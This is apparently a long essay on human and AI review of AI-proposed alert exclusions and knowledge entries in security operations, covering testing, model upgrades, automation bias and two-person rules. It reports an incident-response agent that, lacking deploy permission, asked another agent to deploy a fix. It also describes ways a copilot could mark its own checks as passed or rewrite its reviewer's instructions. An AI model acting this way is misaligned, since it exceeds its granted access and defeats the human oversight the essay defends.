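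I would not read the clean results as proof that the guidance is safe.

Catching all eight known credential threats is compatible with missing up to 31% of such threats, by the same calculation as for the must-alert tests. The reference answers came from analysts' ordinary decisions, some of which may have been wrong. Chen and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to manipulate the alerts. They tested whole guidance documents, and nobody seems to have published a before-and-after test of a single knowledge entry on security alerts.

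Experiments outside security support the case-by-case comparison. Wang and colleagues had four models revise their own instructions for tasks such as mathematics and spreadsheets. When they accepted any revision that raised the average score, the revisions broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases the agent already solved, depending on the model and task. With their case-by-case test, the range was 0% to 5.1%. In *SkillCycle* (2026), only two of ten proposed revisions passed a similar comparison. One rejected revision solved three new tasks but failed six that had been solved before.

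Agents can still learn a lot from feedback. Tablan and colleagues tested agents on 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it was also given the correct actions after a failure. But the feedback was always correct, which an operations centre can't guarantee, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

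### A correct entry in the wrong place

A true entry can still do harm when it is applied outside the cases it was meant for. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, using an agent that repaired programs and wrote its own rules. In each of eight trials, the agent learned a rule about one type of bug, and the rule passed tests on that type. Six of the eight rules lowered the agent's overall score when it applied them to every type of bug, but none did when it applied them only to the original type.

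They also deliberately gave the agent the wrong rule for each task. It scored 0.686, worse than the 0.764 it scored with its starting instructions and no learned rule. It scored 0.862 with the right rule.

These were code repairs, and no comparable study measures how an entry written for one detection rule affects alerts from others. But C has the same weakness, and tests on the PowerShell rule alone would have missed two of the attacks that C hid. A company can't test every entry against every rule, so it makes sense to restrict each entry's retrieval in software and then test a sample of alerts from other rules. In *GraphSkillAA* (2026), between 3.02% and 9.86% of cases outside the locally tested scope went from correct to incorrect after the system merged several edits.

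The company can also limit which alerts the copilot may close. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached a person regardless of the model's output, so a bad entry could not have hidden them.

### Entries that contradict each other

Suppose the company retires the deployment agent in March and somebody records this in a new entry but leaves C in place. The copilot may retrieve both. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two memory systems that returned the same top result for every question. Their answers still differed in accuracy by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another when the model couldn't see the dates. When old and new versions of a fact both remained, their order and visible dates affected the answer.

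Telling the model that a fact is out of date may not be enough. *STALE* (2026) tested 400 conflicts between old and new information and found that models could recognise an outdated memory without acting on the update. It is safer to replace the outdated entry in the pull request that adds the new fact, then run the tests with all remaining entries loaded.

An AI reviewer can help find conflicts. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) uses one to compare old and new instructions and identify rules that an edit deletes, weakens or contradicts. This first check takes little effort, but C would pass it if no earlier entry mentioned the deployment agent.

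A pipeline also has to check whether the source each entry links to as evidence is still current. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies memories whose source records have since been withdrawn or replaced. The links from these memories to their sources are still accurate, so checking the links alone would not show that the sources are out of date.

### Retesting after a model upgrade

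Upgrading the model can change an entry's effect even when its text stays the same. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) found substantial differences between models given identical prompts. Chen and colleagues reached full recall on the past alerts with a second model, but they reran the whole learning process, so the result doesn't show that guidance written with one model is safe with another.

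Tablan and colleagues moved memories between models. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with memories that Mistral Large had collected, and Mistral Large gained even more from Claude's. This is encouraging for the average entry, but here too an average can hide an attack that the assistant no longer detects.

Upgrades can also change what an agent tries to do. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an incident-response agent that had no permission to deploy fixes. After an upgrade, it messaged another AI agent on its own initiative and asked it to deploy a fix. Human review stopped the change. A test that recorded only verdicts would not have revealed this behaviour.

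*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and running it whenever the model, prompts, retrieval method or document collection changes. The company would run all its saved cases with every entry loaded. If the copilot now classifies an attack as benign, the team can remove the entries it retrieved, one at a time, to find the cause.

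The company may not know when to do this, because providers can change a hosted model without clear notice, as *You've Changed* (2025) warns. Running a small set of the same cases every day would give some warning, but only of large changes. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting the effect of one upgrade on a coding task took about 21 runs of each version.

### When to use an exclusion instead

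Proposal B, the exclusion for the agent's full path on the application servers, is meant to do much the same thing as narrow C. On the company's 60 cases, B would suppress all 20 harmless alerts and the alerts for all ten attacks in which an intruder sends commands through the real agent. It would keep the alerts for the other 30 attacks. One run is enough to establish this, and a model upgrade can't change the result.

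Narrow C hides only one of those ten attacks, because the copilot can check the installation schedule. The alert also stays on record if the verdict is wrong, and a good product shows which entry was responsible, as Straka describes for Red Canary's customisations. However, three harmless alerts still reach an analyst, and the company has to keep checking the result.

But once the company has specified the program, the server, the schedule and the installation script, it no longer needs a model to interpret them. After the rule fires, a short script could check each alert against all four and close only those that match. This is probably better than B or C for the deployment agent.

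An entry makes more sense than an exclusion when the fact affects many rules or requires judgement. If the finance department moves to a new payroll provider, several rules may fire on unfamiliar logins, file transfers and emails. Writing an exclusion for each would be slow, and the exclusions would probably be too broad. Unlike an exclusion, an entry can also make the copilot more suspicious. For example, the note that the company retired its deployment agent in March gives the copilot reason to look more closely at any later alert from that program.

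## What a human reviewer can judge from a proposed change

After the tests, a reviewer has to decide whether to merge the change. In the tests, Proposal A (any parent program named `deployagent.exe`) hid three attacks and Proposal B (the full path, on application servers only) hid one, but the tests can't show whether either result is acceptable at this company.

### Four questions

A reviewer has to find out whether the activity is harmless at this company, whether the exclusion could be narrower, whether an attacker could meet its conditions, and what else would catch the attack. The reviewer can answer part of each question from the proposed change and the stored data.

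| Question | What the change and the data show | What someone has to know about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Is the activity harmless here? | How analysts closed the past alerts | Whether IT runs this agent and ordered these installations |
| Could the exclusion be narrower? | Which other fields all 392 alerts share | Whether IT plans to move the agent or add servers |
| Could an attacker satisfy it? | Whether an ordinary program can match the name or path | Who can write to the folder, and who can send the agent commands |
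| What else would catch the attack? | Which other rules in the repository cover it | Which of those rules are live and still receive logs |

A proposal's narrowness is the easiest thing to judge. All 392 alerts share a folder and a group of servers, so a reviewer who can see the alerts will ask why Proposal A isn't limited to that folder or those servers. The text also shows that an ordinary program could satisfy Proposal A, which was true of 64.1% of the path exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied. But the text of Proposal B doesn't show who can send commands through the real agent.

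A reviewer has to do more work to find out what else would catch the attack. A search of the repository may turn up two other rules for suspicious PowerShell commands. If the deployment agent triggered those too, the team has probably excluded it from them as well, in which case they would miss the attack too.

The hardest question is whether the activity is harmless. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university's security operations centre and studied 108 alert tickets on which analysts used it. The assistant was often uncertain about alerts for Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts closed 15 of these alerts as benign, because students on that network run their own devices and a tunnel is ordinary there. None of the tools that the assistant could query held that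 fact. (It doesn't prove that any particular tunnel is harmless, of course. An intruder at a university can set one up too.)

For 22.5% of the sampled changes, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's rater couldn't tell from the text whether the change narrowed a rule.

Sigma's reviewers lack local knowledge because they approve rules for networks they have never seen. In *Credible Threat Detection?*, Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) examined quality control in the Sigma repository, where contributors keep tuning rules in response to false positives that users report. The researchers found evidence that people evaluate the rules informally and that some contributors are inexperienced. They also compared rules that had moved between Sigma and commercial SIEM vendors, in either direction, and found that the versions had diverged. Some community edits to commercial rules made them easier to evade, but the evidence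 for this is anecdotal and doesn't show how often it happens.

Virkud and colleagues recommend more systematic and automated checks, and built a tool that flags duplicates of existing rules. Rajendran (2026) reports an audit of more than 2,000 public cloud rules from Sigma and Elastic, which found significant defects in one in three, including references to log fields that don't exist. A person who doesn't know the log format can read such a rule several times without noticing the error, which is another reason to automate the checks a script can do.

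### Security analysts who see an AI verdict

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on people reviewing AI-proposed exclusions. The closest is a randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing agent by a Microsoft researcher. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 external security analysts to classify 25 reported emails each. One group of 52 had no AI. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open its written reasons. (The remaining 59 worked through the emails in the agent's order without knowing about the agent.)

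The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes. Bono changed the verdict on ten malicious emails to "not malicious", attaching a plausible reason, and changed the verdict on five harmless emails to "malicious". Each analyst's queue contained one mistake of each kind.

| Agent's verdict | What the figures measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
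| Wrongly "not malicious" | Attacks that analysts missed | 17% | **46%** |
| Correctly "not malicious" | Harmless emails that analysts cleared | 65% | **86%** |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Harmless emails that analysts flagged | 48% | 54% |
| Correctly "malicious" | Attacks that analysts caught | 82% | 88% |

When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 2.7 times as often as analysts without AI (p = 0.001). Its "malicious" verdicts made no clear difference, whether right or wrong. So analysts kept checking the agent's alarms but were less careful when it reported no attack.

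Some of that trust was reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and the pay rewarded speed as well as accuracy. The order of the emails may also have contributed. The group with AI always saw the wrongly cleared attack after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, while the other group saw its emails in random order.

Overall accuracy would hide this problem. Seeing the verdicts led each analyst, on average, to clear about four more of the 19 harmless emails (19 × 0.21) but miss 0.29 more attacks. Bono concludes that the agent should close emails it considers harmless without human review, because people add little by checking them.

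That is a poor guide for exclusions, though it may be defensible for emails, where a wrong verdict means one missed attack. Every proposed exclusion comes with a verdict that the activity is harmless, the kind of verdict these analysts checked badly, and one wrong approval hides every later alert that matches the exclusion.

Other research suggests the effect may be smaller. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of automation bias, following a machine's bad advice and missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work.

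Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar job, and the effect was still large. But they were judging another company's email. A reviewer who knows their own company's servers may be better able to notice a false claim about them.

Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance above hallucination among their concerns about language models, but many still wanted to adopt the models because of competitive pressure.

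### Reviewers of AI-written code

Software developers report that they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries with experience of such changes. They found that 61.1% required more evidence for an AI's pull request than for a person's. If a doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block approval of an AI's request, compared with 19.4% for a person's. For AI-written changes, respondents also said they relied less on test coverage and more on working through the critical cases themselves.

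Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Many exclusions add only a line or two to a rule, and a reviewer who sees just those lines can't tell how much the rule already excludes. For example, the rule that guards Windows login credentials already had seven exclusion blocks when Florian Roth added `taskhostw.exe` to one of them.

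*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. A security team can require human approval, but that doesn't guarantee the reviewer will read the change carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations working on AI and found that human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand changed lines as signs of AI use grew. The drop also appeared in changes with no sign of AI, so the cause may be reviewers' growing workload rather than who or what wrote a particular change.

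*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests. Until somebody runs them, Bono's trial is probably the best guide to how a security reviewer will behave.

### How a fluent justification anchors the reviewer

Suppose the pull request for Proposal A opens with two sentences that could both be true: "The deployment agent is an authorised tool that runs encoded PowerShell during routine installations. Analysts closed all 392 alerts as benign."

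A reviewer who starts from the copilot's explanation only has to check that the log records are consistent with it, rather than work out from the records what the activity was. They will be consistent, because the copilot wrote the explanation to fit them. Nothing in the explanation suggests that a different program could have the same name. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a first judgement pulls later ones towards it. A second approver who reads the same explanation first is anchored in the same way.

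Bono's invented mistakes show that a reason can be convincing without having much to do with the case. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, the trial used a reason the agent had written about a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono checked only that no detail obviously conflicted with the new email. The trial didn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdicts, so the reasons may have had little effect by themselves. But the 46% who missed the attack evidently didn't spot the mistake from the reason given.

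Reasons for a "harmless" verdict are also hard to check. In one of Bono's samples, the agent cleared an email partly because its analysis had found no evidence of phishing, scams or malware. To verify that, an analyst has to repeat the search. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% of practitioners in a SANS survey reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response. Confident but wrong output was among the main shortcomings.

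The research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests two ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. The first is to provide explanations, which can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The second is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Reviewers could therefore read the log records in a pull request and say what they think the activity is before they see the copilot's explanation. This takes longer, so a team might do it only for exclusions on its most important rules.

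Banstola and colleagues found that the form of the evidence affected whether analysts trusted and used their AI assistant. At first, the assistant reported its lookup results as text. The results were correct, but analysts didn't trust them, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. They used the assistant on three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then had ordinary software attach a screenshot of each page the assistant consulted. Over the next nine weeks, analysts used the assistant on 105 of the studied tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. They could tell that the results were real because the model couldn't make images.

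A genuine screenshot can still support a false conclusion. One alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading. The assistant looked up that malware and reported it as though it were on the computer in question. The lookup was real, but only the original alert and the computer's logs could show that the malware had never been there. (The analyst closed the ticket as benign.)

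### What a proposal should contain

*Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* describes an AI agent that reads closed cases and opens pull requests. In its example, an analyst comments that the user jack.torrance may run ScreenConnect, a remote-access tool, and asks for an exclusion wherever the computer's name is *not* `desktop-7xl2kp3`. The agent instead drafts an exclusion for that user on that computer, which is much narrower and probably what the analyst meant. But the agent doesn't say in its commit message that it reversed the analyst's condition.

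The pull request in this workflow links to the case and includes the analyst's comment, the changes and the expected effect on false positives. The reviewer's checklist also covers blind spots and whether the rule still detects real threats. The pipeline runs sample events and a backtest, but nothing in the request shows which attacks the exclusion would hide or what else would catch them. A checklist doesn't ensure good exclusions. This one includes a warning against excluding entire subnets, but an example further down the same page excludes a development network of 65,536 addresses.

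For Proposal A, a more useful request might look like this, with invented results:

```text
Stop alerting when the parent program is named deployagent.exe

Alerts removed      392 of 400 in the past 30 days (full list attached)
How they closed     20 opened by an analyst, 372 closed in bulk
Raw events          10 chosen at random, plus the 10 least typical
Contrary evidence   3 of the 392 match no scheduled installation
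Attacks hidden      1. fake agent in a temporary folder
                    2. real agent on a laptop
                    3. real agent on an application server
Other rules         attack 1 sets off "program run from temporary folder"
                    attacks 2 and 3 set off nothing
Narrower version    Proposal B removes the same 392 alerts
                    and hides only attack 3
```

The raw events need careful selection. If three of the 392 alerts came from an intruder, ten chosen at random would probably include none of them:

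(382 × 381 × 380) / (392 × 391 × 390) ≈ 0.93

The reviewer would have to read 247 records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A script can do better by picking the records with the rarest commands, users or times of day. The copilot shouldn't choose the sample, because it may pick the events that best illustrate its explanation.

Contrary evidence should come from the original investigations as well as from outside sources such as the installation schedule. In 26 of the 108 tickets that Banstola and colleagues studied, the analyst deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report. The analysts may well have been right, but a tuning system that reads only the final reports would miss that uncertainty, and so would the reviewer.

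A copilot can also look for reasons why its own verdict might be wrong. Tsegai and colleagues built a triage system, AIDA, that challenges its first conclusion before it decides. It escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five ordinary approaches had missed. The challenge may not explain most of that result, because all 31 reversals the researchers describe correctly cleared harmless alerts that AIDA had first escalated. AIDA also searched the logs more successfully. Only ten of its 225 attack investigations had an empty search result, compared with 97 to 208 for each of the other approaches. A "contrary evidence" section therefore helps a reviewer little if it contains only the copilot's arguments against its own verdict. It should list the searches the copilot ran and attach the records they returned.

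To check what coverage remains, the pipeline can replay the hidden attacks against every live rule, with all existing exclusions in place. This is more reliable than looking for rules with the same ATT&CK label, because those rules may exclude the same agent.

The narrower version should be ready to merge, so that a reviewer who sees both versions can choose the better one without extra work. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts tended either to keep the assistant's draft nearly whole or to change it heavily. The final report was at least 95% similar to the draft on 59 of the 108 tickets and less than 75% similar on 28. If reviewers treat exclusions the same way, a reviewer who receives only Proposal A must either accept its faults or redo the work.

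A reviewer can reject Proposal A from this evidence without knowing anything about the company, because Proposal B removes the same alerts and hides fewer attacks. For Proposal B, the reviewer still needs to call the server team about the three unscheduled commands. If the team can't explain the commands, the company should investigate a possible intrusion before it excludes anything.

For a knowledge entry such as Proposal C, the request should list the test cases where the entry changed the copilot's verdict, with attacks first, instead of the removed alerts.

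### The alternative is often a hurried person

AI-prepared proposals should be compared with what busy teams produce, because few teams have a careful reviewer with an afternoon to spare. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a SANS survey in which two thirds of operations centres couldn't keep up with their alerts, and adds that many organisations never investigate nearly half of theirs. Human-written proposals are often thin, like Roth's four-word message about Aurora. A copilot could assemble the evidence for Proposal A in minutes, while a tired engineer at the end of a shift probably wouldn't assemble it.

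Analysts perform better with AI on average. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) compared analysts who investigated simulated alerts with and without a product from Dropzone AI. The study had 148 participants, according to a press release on Business Wire. Those with the product were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate, and their work stayed complete and detailed even when they were tired. In Bono's trial, the agent's help raised a combined measure of precision and recall by 77% when the agent closed the harmless emails itself and made no mistakes.

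These results make a good case for letting AI prepare the evidence, but a weaker one for showing reviewers its verdict. The headline figures are averages, and Bono's trial shows that an average can improve while people miss more of the attacks the AI has wrongly cleared. Both studies also examined vendors' products, and neither involved exclusions.

Experienced analysts can sometimes use an AI's evidence without accepting its conclusion. In Banstola and colleagues' study, analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. When they disagreed, they nearly always chose a less serious verdict. In all seven outright conflicts, the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Analysts chose a more serious verdict than the assistant's on just two of the 108 tickets. Someone reviewing an exclusion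 has to make this rarer kind of correction, objecting when the AI has wrongly called something harmless.

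## Two-person rules when an AI system writes the change

A two-person rule protects a company when one person makes a mistake, acts dishonestly or has their account taken over. Suppose an employee wants to hide a theft and proposes excluding every program named `deployagent.exe` (Proposal A), with a plausible message about noisy alerts. If the employee can merge the change alone, the plan works. If a colleague has to approve it, the employee, or an intruder using the employee's password, must fool or recruit that colleague. The rule is less reliable against an honest mistake, because the colleague may make it too.

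When an analyst asks a copilot for an exclusion and then approves the result, two accounts have taken part but only one person.

### How a repository enforces the rule

On GitHub, a team starts by protecting the main branch so that every change has to go through a pull request. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists the further settings. The team chooses how many approvals a request needs, and only accounts with write access to the repository can give them. It can also name code owners, who must approve changes to particular files. If a file has several owners, only one has to approve, so naming two owners doesn't create a two-person rule. A separate setting can require up to ten approvals from a chosen team when a request changes certain files. The invented company could require two for its most important rules and one for the rest.

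Other GitHub settings can weaken the two-person rule. If someone adds a commit after a colleague has approved, the approval still stands unless the team has set GitHub to dismiss it. A milder option requires approval from someone other than the last person to push a commit. Administrators can also let chosen people, teams or apps bypass the rules, and anyone who can edit the rules can switch them off.

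The test results need protection too. Unless the team specifies which app must report a required check, any account with write permission can set that check's result. A copilot with that permission could therefore mark the must-alert tests as passed.

### What the standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two-person rule dual authorization. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) includes a general version for any action an organisation selects: "Dual authorization mechanisms require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute." A second version, CM-5(4), applies to selected parts of a system, where changes "cannot occur unless two qualified individuals approve and implement such changes". Both people must have the skill to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable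 for it. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

CM-3, NIST's control on configuration changes, requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, then review each proposed change of those types and approve or reject it "with explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses". NIST's examples include changes to operational procedures, and a standing instruction to a copilot is much like an operational procedure. A company that follows CM-3 could reasonably control changes to knowledge entries as well as exclusions.

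These passages contain no explicit rule on whether an automated account can be one of the two individuals. The requirements for expertise and accountability suggest it can't. NIST's general discussion of access describes software as "processes acting on behalf of users", which supports treating a copilot and the analyst who instructed it as one party. Automation has other roles in the catalogue, such as notifying approvers, blocking a change until they respond and deploying it afterwards.

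SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing software as it is built, requires two-party review at the highest of the four levels in its *Source* track, part of the current version 1.2. At that level, changes to a protected branch "MUST be agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". A trusted person is a human "authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes to the source". The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. A copilot isn't a human, so if it counts as the uploader, the change needs two human reviewers.

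Approval must cover the final version of the change, including any edits made during review. SLSA's assurance that a branch has two-party review also depends on continuous enforcement. If an administrator switches the rule off and someone merges a change while it is off, the organisation has to start a new record from a later version.

SLSA calls an approved automated account a trusted robot, defined as "Automation authorized by the organization to act in explicitly defined contexts". No single person may be able to influence its identity or code. It can't count as one of the two people, but an organisation may permanently exempt it from the review requirement. One example is Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's outside software.

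A copilot that writes exclusions is a poor candidate for such an exception. Its changes vary much more than Dependabot's, and a single analyst may be able to steer what it proposes with a request or a stored lesson, even though neither alters its code.

Exceptions for file types are also risky. An earlier version of SLSA required two people to review every change, "even changes authored by robots", and warned against exempting documentation files, such as those ending in `.md`. Many AI tools read their instructions from files with that ending. A company that exempts them could let Proposal C, the knowledge entry about the deployment agent, through without review.

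### Who counts as a person

Suppose an analyst asks the copilot to stop the deployment alerts. The copilot writes Proposal A and opens a pull request from its own account, and the analyst approves it. If the analyst is wrong about the deployment agent, or an intruder is using the analyst's account, no other person has had a chance to notice. The copilot might object, but whoever controls the analyst's account can rephrase the request.

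In repositories that require approvals, someone other than the person who asked GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, for a change must approve it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* currently states that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number", and an earlier version of GitHub's documentation makes clear that "you" means the person who asked for the change. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that each commit names the requester as a co-author, so a later investigator can see who started the work.

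The documented rule covers only Copilot. If another vendor's agent opens a pull request from its own account, GitHub may treat the analyst who requested it as an ordinary reviewer. If the agent works through the analyst's account instead, GitHub treats the analyst as the author and correctly stops them from approving the pull request, but the history may not show that an AI system wrote the change.

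Sometimes nobody requests the change. For example, Panther's tuning loop can open a pull request after an analyst closes an alert. A single approval then means only one person has agreed to the change, so SLSA's option of two reviewers fits better.

GitHub now also lets administrators count Copilot's approvals of pull requests toward the required number, though the feature is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. The announcement about approvals doesn't exclude those requests. A repository that requires one approval might therefore accept an exclusion that Copilot both wrote and approved, and a team should test this before turning the feature on.

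Copilot's reviewer also reads its instructions from the branch under review, according to GitHub's documentation. A pull request can therefore change the instructions for its own review. Administrators can list which file paths Copilot may approve, so the detection team can leave its rules, tests and knowledge entries off that list.

GitHub addressed a similar problem in 2022 by adding a setting that stops GitHub Actions, its automation service, from approving pull requests. GitHub (2022) explained that a user could otherwise meet the approval requirement without another user's review.

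The possible rules differ in how many people have to approve the finished text:

| Rule | What is enough to merge | People who approve the finished text | Can the requester get a change merged without another person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot counts as a person | The requester's approval | 1 | Yes |
| An AI reviewer can supply the approval | The AI reviewer's approval | 0 | Yes |
| The requester counts as the author | One colleague's approval | 1 | No |
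| The requester must also sign off the finished text | The requester's and one colleague's approval | 2 | No |
| The requester doesn't count | Two colleagues' approval | 2 | No |

GitHub's rule for Copilot matches the third row if the repository requires one approval. It stops a requester from acting alone, but the requester asked for the change before the text existed and may never have read it. An analyst who typed "stop these alerts" hasn't agreed to exclude every program named `deployagent.exe`, so it's doubtful that the rule meets SLSA's requirement for two people to agree to the change. Having the requester sign off on the finished text fixes this and adds only a few minutes. Approval from two colleagues besides the requester would be safer still, but many teams don't have three people available.

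The second person also has to be independent. An independent approver of an exclusion or a knowledge entry is a person who:

- did not request, write or edit the change, or close most of the alerts behind it
- examines the log records before reading the copilot's explanation
- knows enough about the rule and the activity to refuse, and is free to do so

GitHub can check only part of the first condition, and only by comparing accounts. One person might have two accounts, so an older draft of SLSA advised organisations to match every account to a particular person.

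### How much a second reviewer helps

Let *p* be the chance that a reviewer misses a bad change, and suppose two reviewers have the same *p*. If their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both miss it is:

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance when their errors are independent, and the second is the extra chance from making the same mistakes. The table uses *p* = 0.2.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss the change | If the first misses it, chance that the second does too |
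|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 92% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

If each reviewer misses 20% of bad changes, requiring two reviewers cuts the misses to 4% when their errors are independent, but only to 12% when their errors are correlated at *r* = 0.5, for the same amount of work.

Reviewers don't need to talk to each other for their errors to correlate. Suppose two people read the same copilot summary of each bad exclusion. For four exclusions in five the summary is accurate, and each person misses the problem 5% of the time. For the fifth, the summary leaves out the attack that the exclusion would hide, and each person misses it 80% of the time. Each of them still misses 20% overall, but the chance that both miss a bad exclusion is:

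0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%

That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, although the two reviewers never influenced each other directly.

A shared summary can also raise *p*. In Bono's phishing trial, a wrong "not malicious" verdict raised the share of missed attacks from 17% to 46%. Even if their errors were otherwise independent, two analysts who had both seen such a verdict would miss 0.46² ≈ 21% of attacks, more than the 17% missed by one analyst working without it. The trial used emails, and the figures for exclusions may differ. But a company could get a better check from one person who hasn't read the summary than from two who have.

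Two instances of one model are probably more alike than two people, because they share their training and often their instructions. At *r* = 0.9, the second instance would catch only 8 of every 100 bad changes that the first missed. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for exclusions, but a majority vote over three investigations did not fix the system that Tsegai and colleagues tested. Clinton argues that Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents don't share blind spots, but gives no measurements.

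Separate agents can also act together. At Anthropic, one agent asked another to push a fix, and a human review gate caught it. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to cover its access to other agents. If a copilot can send messages to the agent that reviews its exclusions, a company shouldn't treat the two as independent.

A second reviewer may make the first less careful, since each can assume the other has checked. If the correlation between their misses is *r* = 0.5, two reviewers who each miss 31% of bad changes do no better together than one who misses 20%.

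A company could estimate *r* by planting faulty exclusions in a copy of the repository that can't deploy anything. If two reviewers each miss 10 out of 50 and share six of those misses, *r* is 0.5. Independent reviewers would share about two. Fifty exclusions give only a rough estimate, but it is enough to distinguish a second reviewer who really checks from one who nearly always agrees with the first.

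The formula applies to honest mistakes. When the requester is dishonest, their own approval catches nothing, so even a mediocre second reviewer makes a large difference. A colleague who misses 20% of bad changes would stop 80% of the requester's attempts, or fewer if the requester designs them to fool that colleague.

### Small teams, nights and emergencies

SLSA (2025) describes two-party review as "the strongest control we have against many of the threats" to source code. SLSA put off including it because supporters and opponents disagreed for a long time over the burden of a second approver. Large companies often adopt two-party review early, but a project with one maintainer can't. SLSA eventually put it at the top level so that small projects could still reach the lower three. SLSA also recommends that reviewers concentrate on security rather than trivial matters such as variable names.

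Reading the changes may not take long. The example dashboard in *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* shows 15 rules tuned in a week. If each second approval took 15 minutes, the total would be just under four hours a week, which a team of ten could spare more easily than a team of two. The workflow assigns technical review to a detection engineer and operational review to the head of the operations centre, with a security architect approving high-risk changes. In a small team, one person may do both the technical and operational reviews, so a company should check that two different people have reviewed each change.

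The second approver doesn't have to work in security. For the deployment exclusions, an engineer from the server team could be the better choice, because they know which installations the company scheduled. They would need write access to the repository for GitHub to count their approval, and someone would have to explain to them what the rule detects.

A person who works alone can wait a day and reread the log records without the copilot's summary. This may catch some mistakes, but it doesn't help if an intruder controls the account.

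At night, when there may be only one analyst on shift, waiting for a second reviewer is a bigger problem than the time it takes to read the change. The deployment agent's alerts arrive at about 13 a day and can wait until morning. A rule that fires 4,000 times in a night, like the one in Fortuna's example, could hide a real attack before anyone else starts work.

NIST advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization when safety requires an immediate response. It also describes an "audited override", which lets people in specified roles bypass an automated control under specified conditions. NIST's examples, such as a threat to human life, are much more serious than a flood of alerts, but a security team can use the same approach. The analyst on shift could add a narrow exclusion to one rule without a second approver, as long as they record a reason, and the exclusion would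 end automatically the next day.

GitHub can let both the people on call and apps bypass the approval rule, but the copilot shouldn't have that permission. The copilot can draft the emergency exclusion in a minute or so and leave the decision to the analyst.

The next day, an independent approver should review the exclusion and the records it matched overnight. They should also find out what caused the flood, because an intruder could create one to get an exclusion approved in a hurry. The exclusion should still end on time if no approver is available. The company should count these emergencies, because frequent ones could mean that the normal process is too slow or that people are avoiding it.

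Removing an exclusion usually produces more alerts, so one person could have standing permission to revert an exclusion at any hour, with a colleague checking afterwards. On GitHub, the team would have to set this up, because a revert also changes the protected branch and would normally wait for the same approvals.

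## Reviewing many changes quickly

The invented company's reviewer has 120 minutes a day for proposed suppressions and needs about ten minutes for each, so they can review about 12 a day. If 40 arrive each day, the reviewer must either leave 28 unreviewed or spend only three minutes on each. Leaving 28 a day would create a backlog of 140 proposals after one working week, which is almost 12 days' work. Requiring a second approver would double the time needed to review all 40 at ten minutes each, from 400 minutes a day to 800.

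Waits grow long even before the queue overflows, because proposals arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average number of days from submission to decision is:

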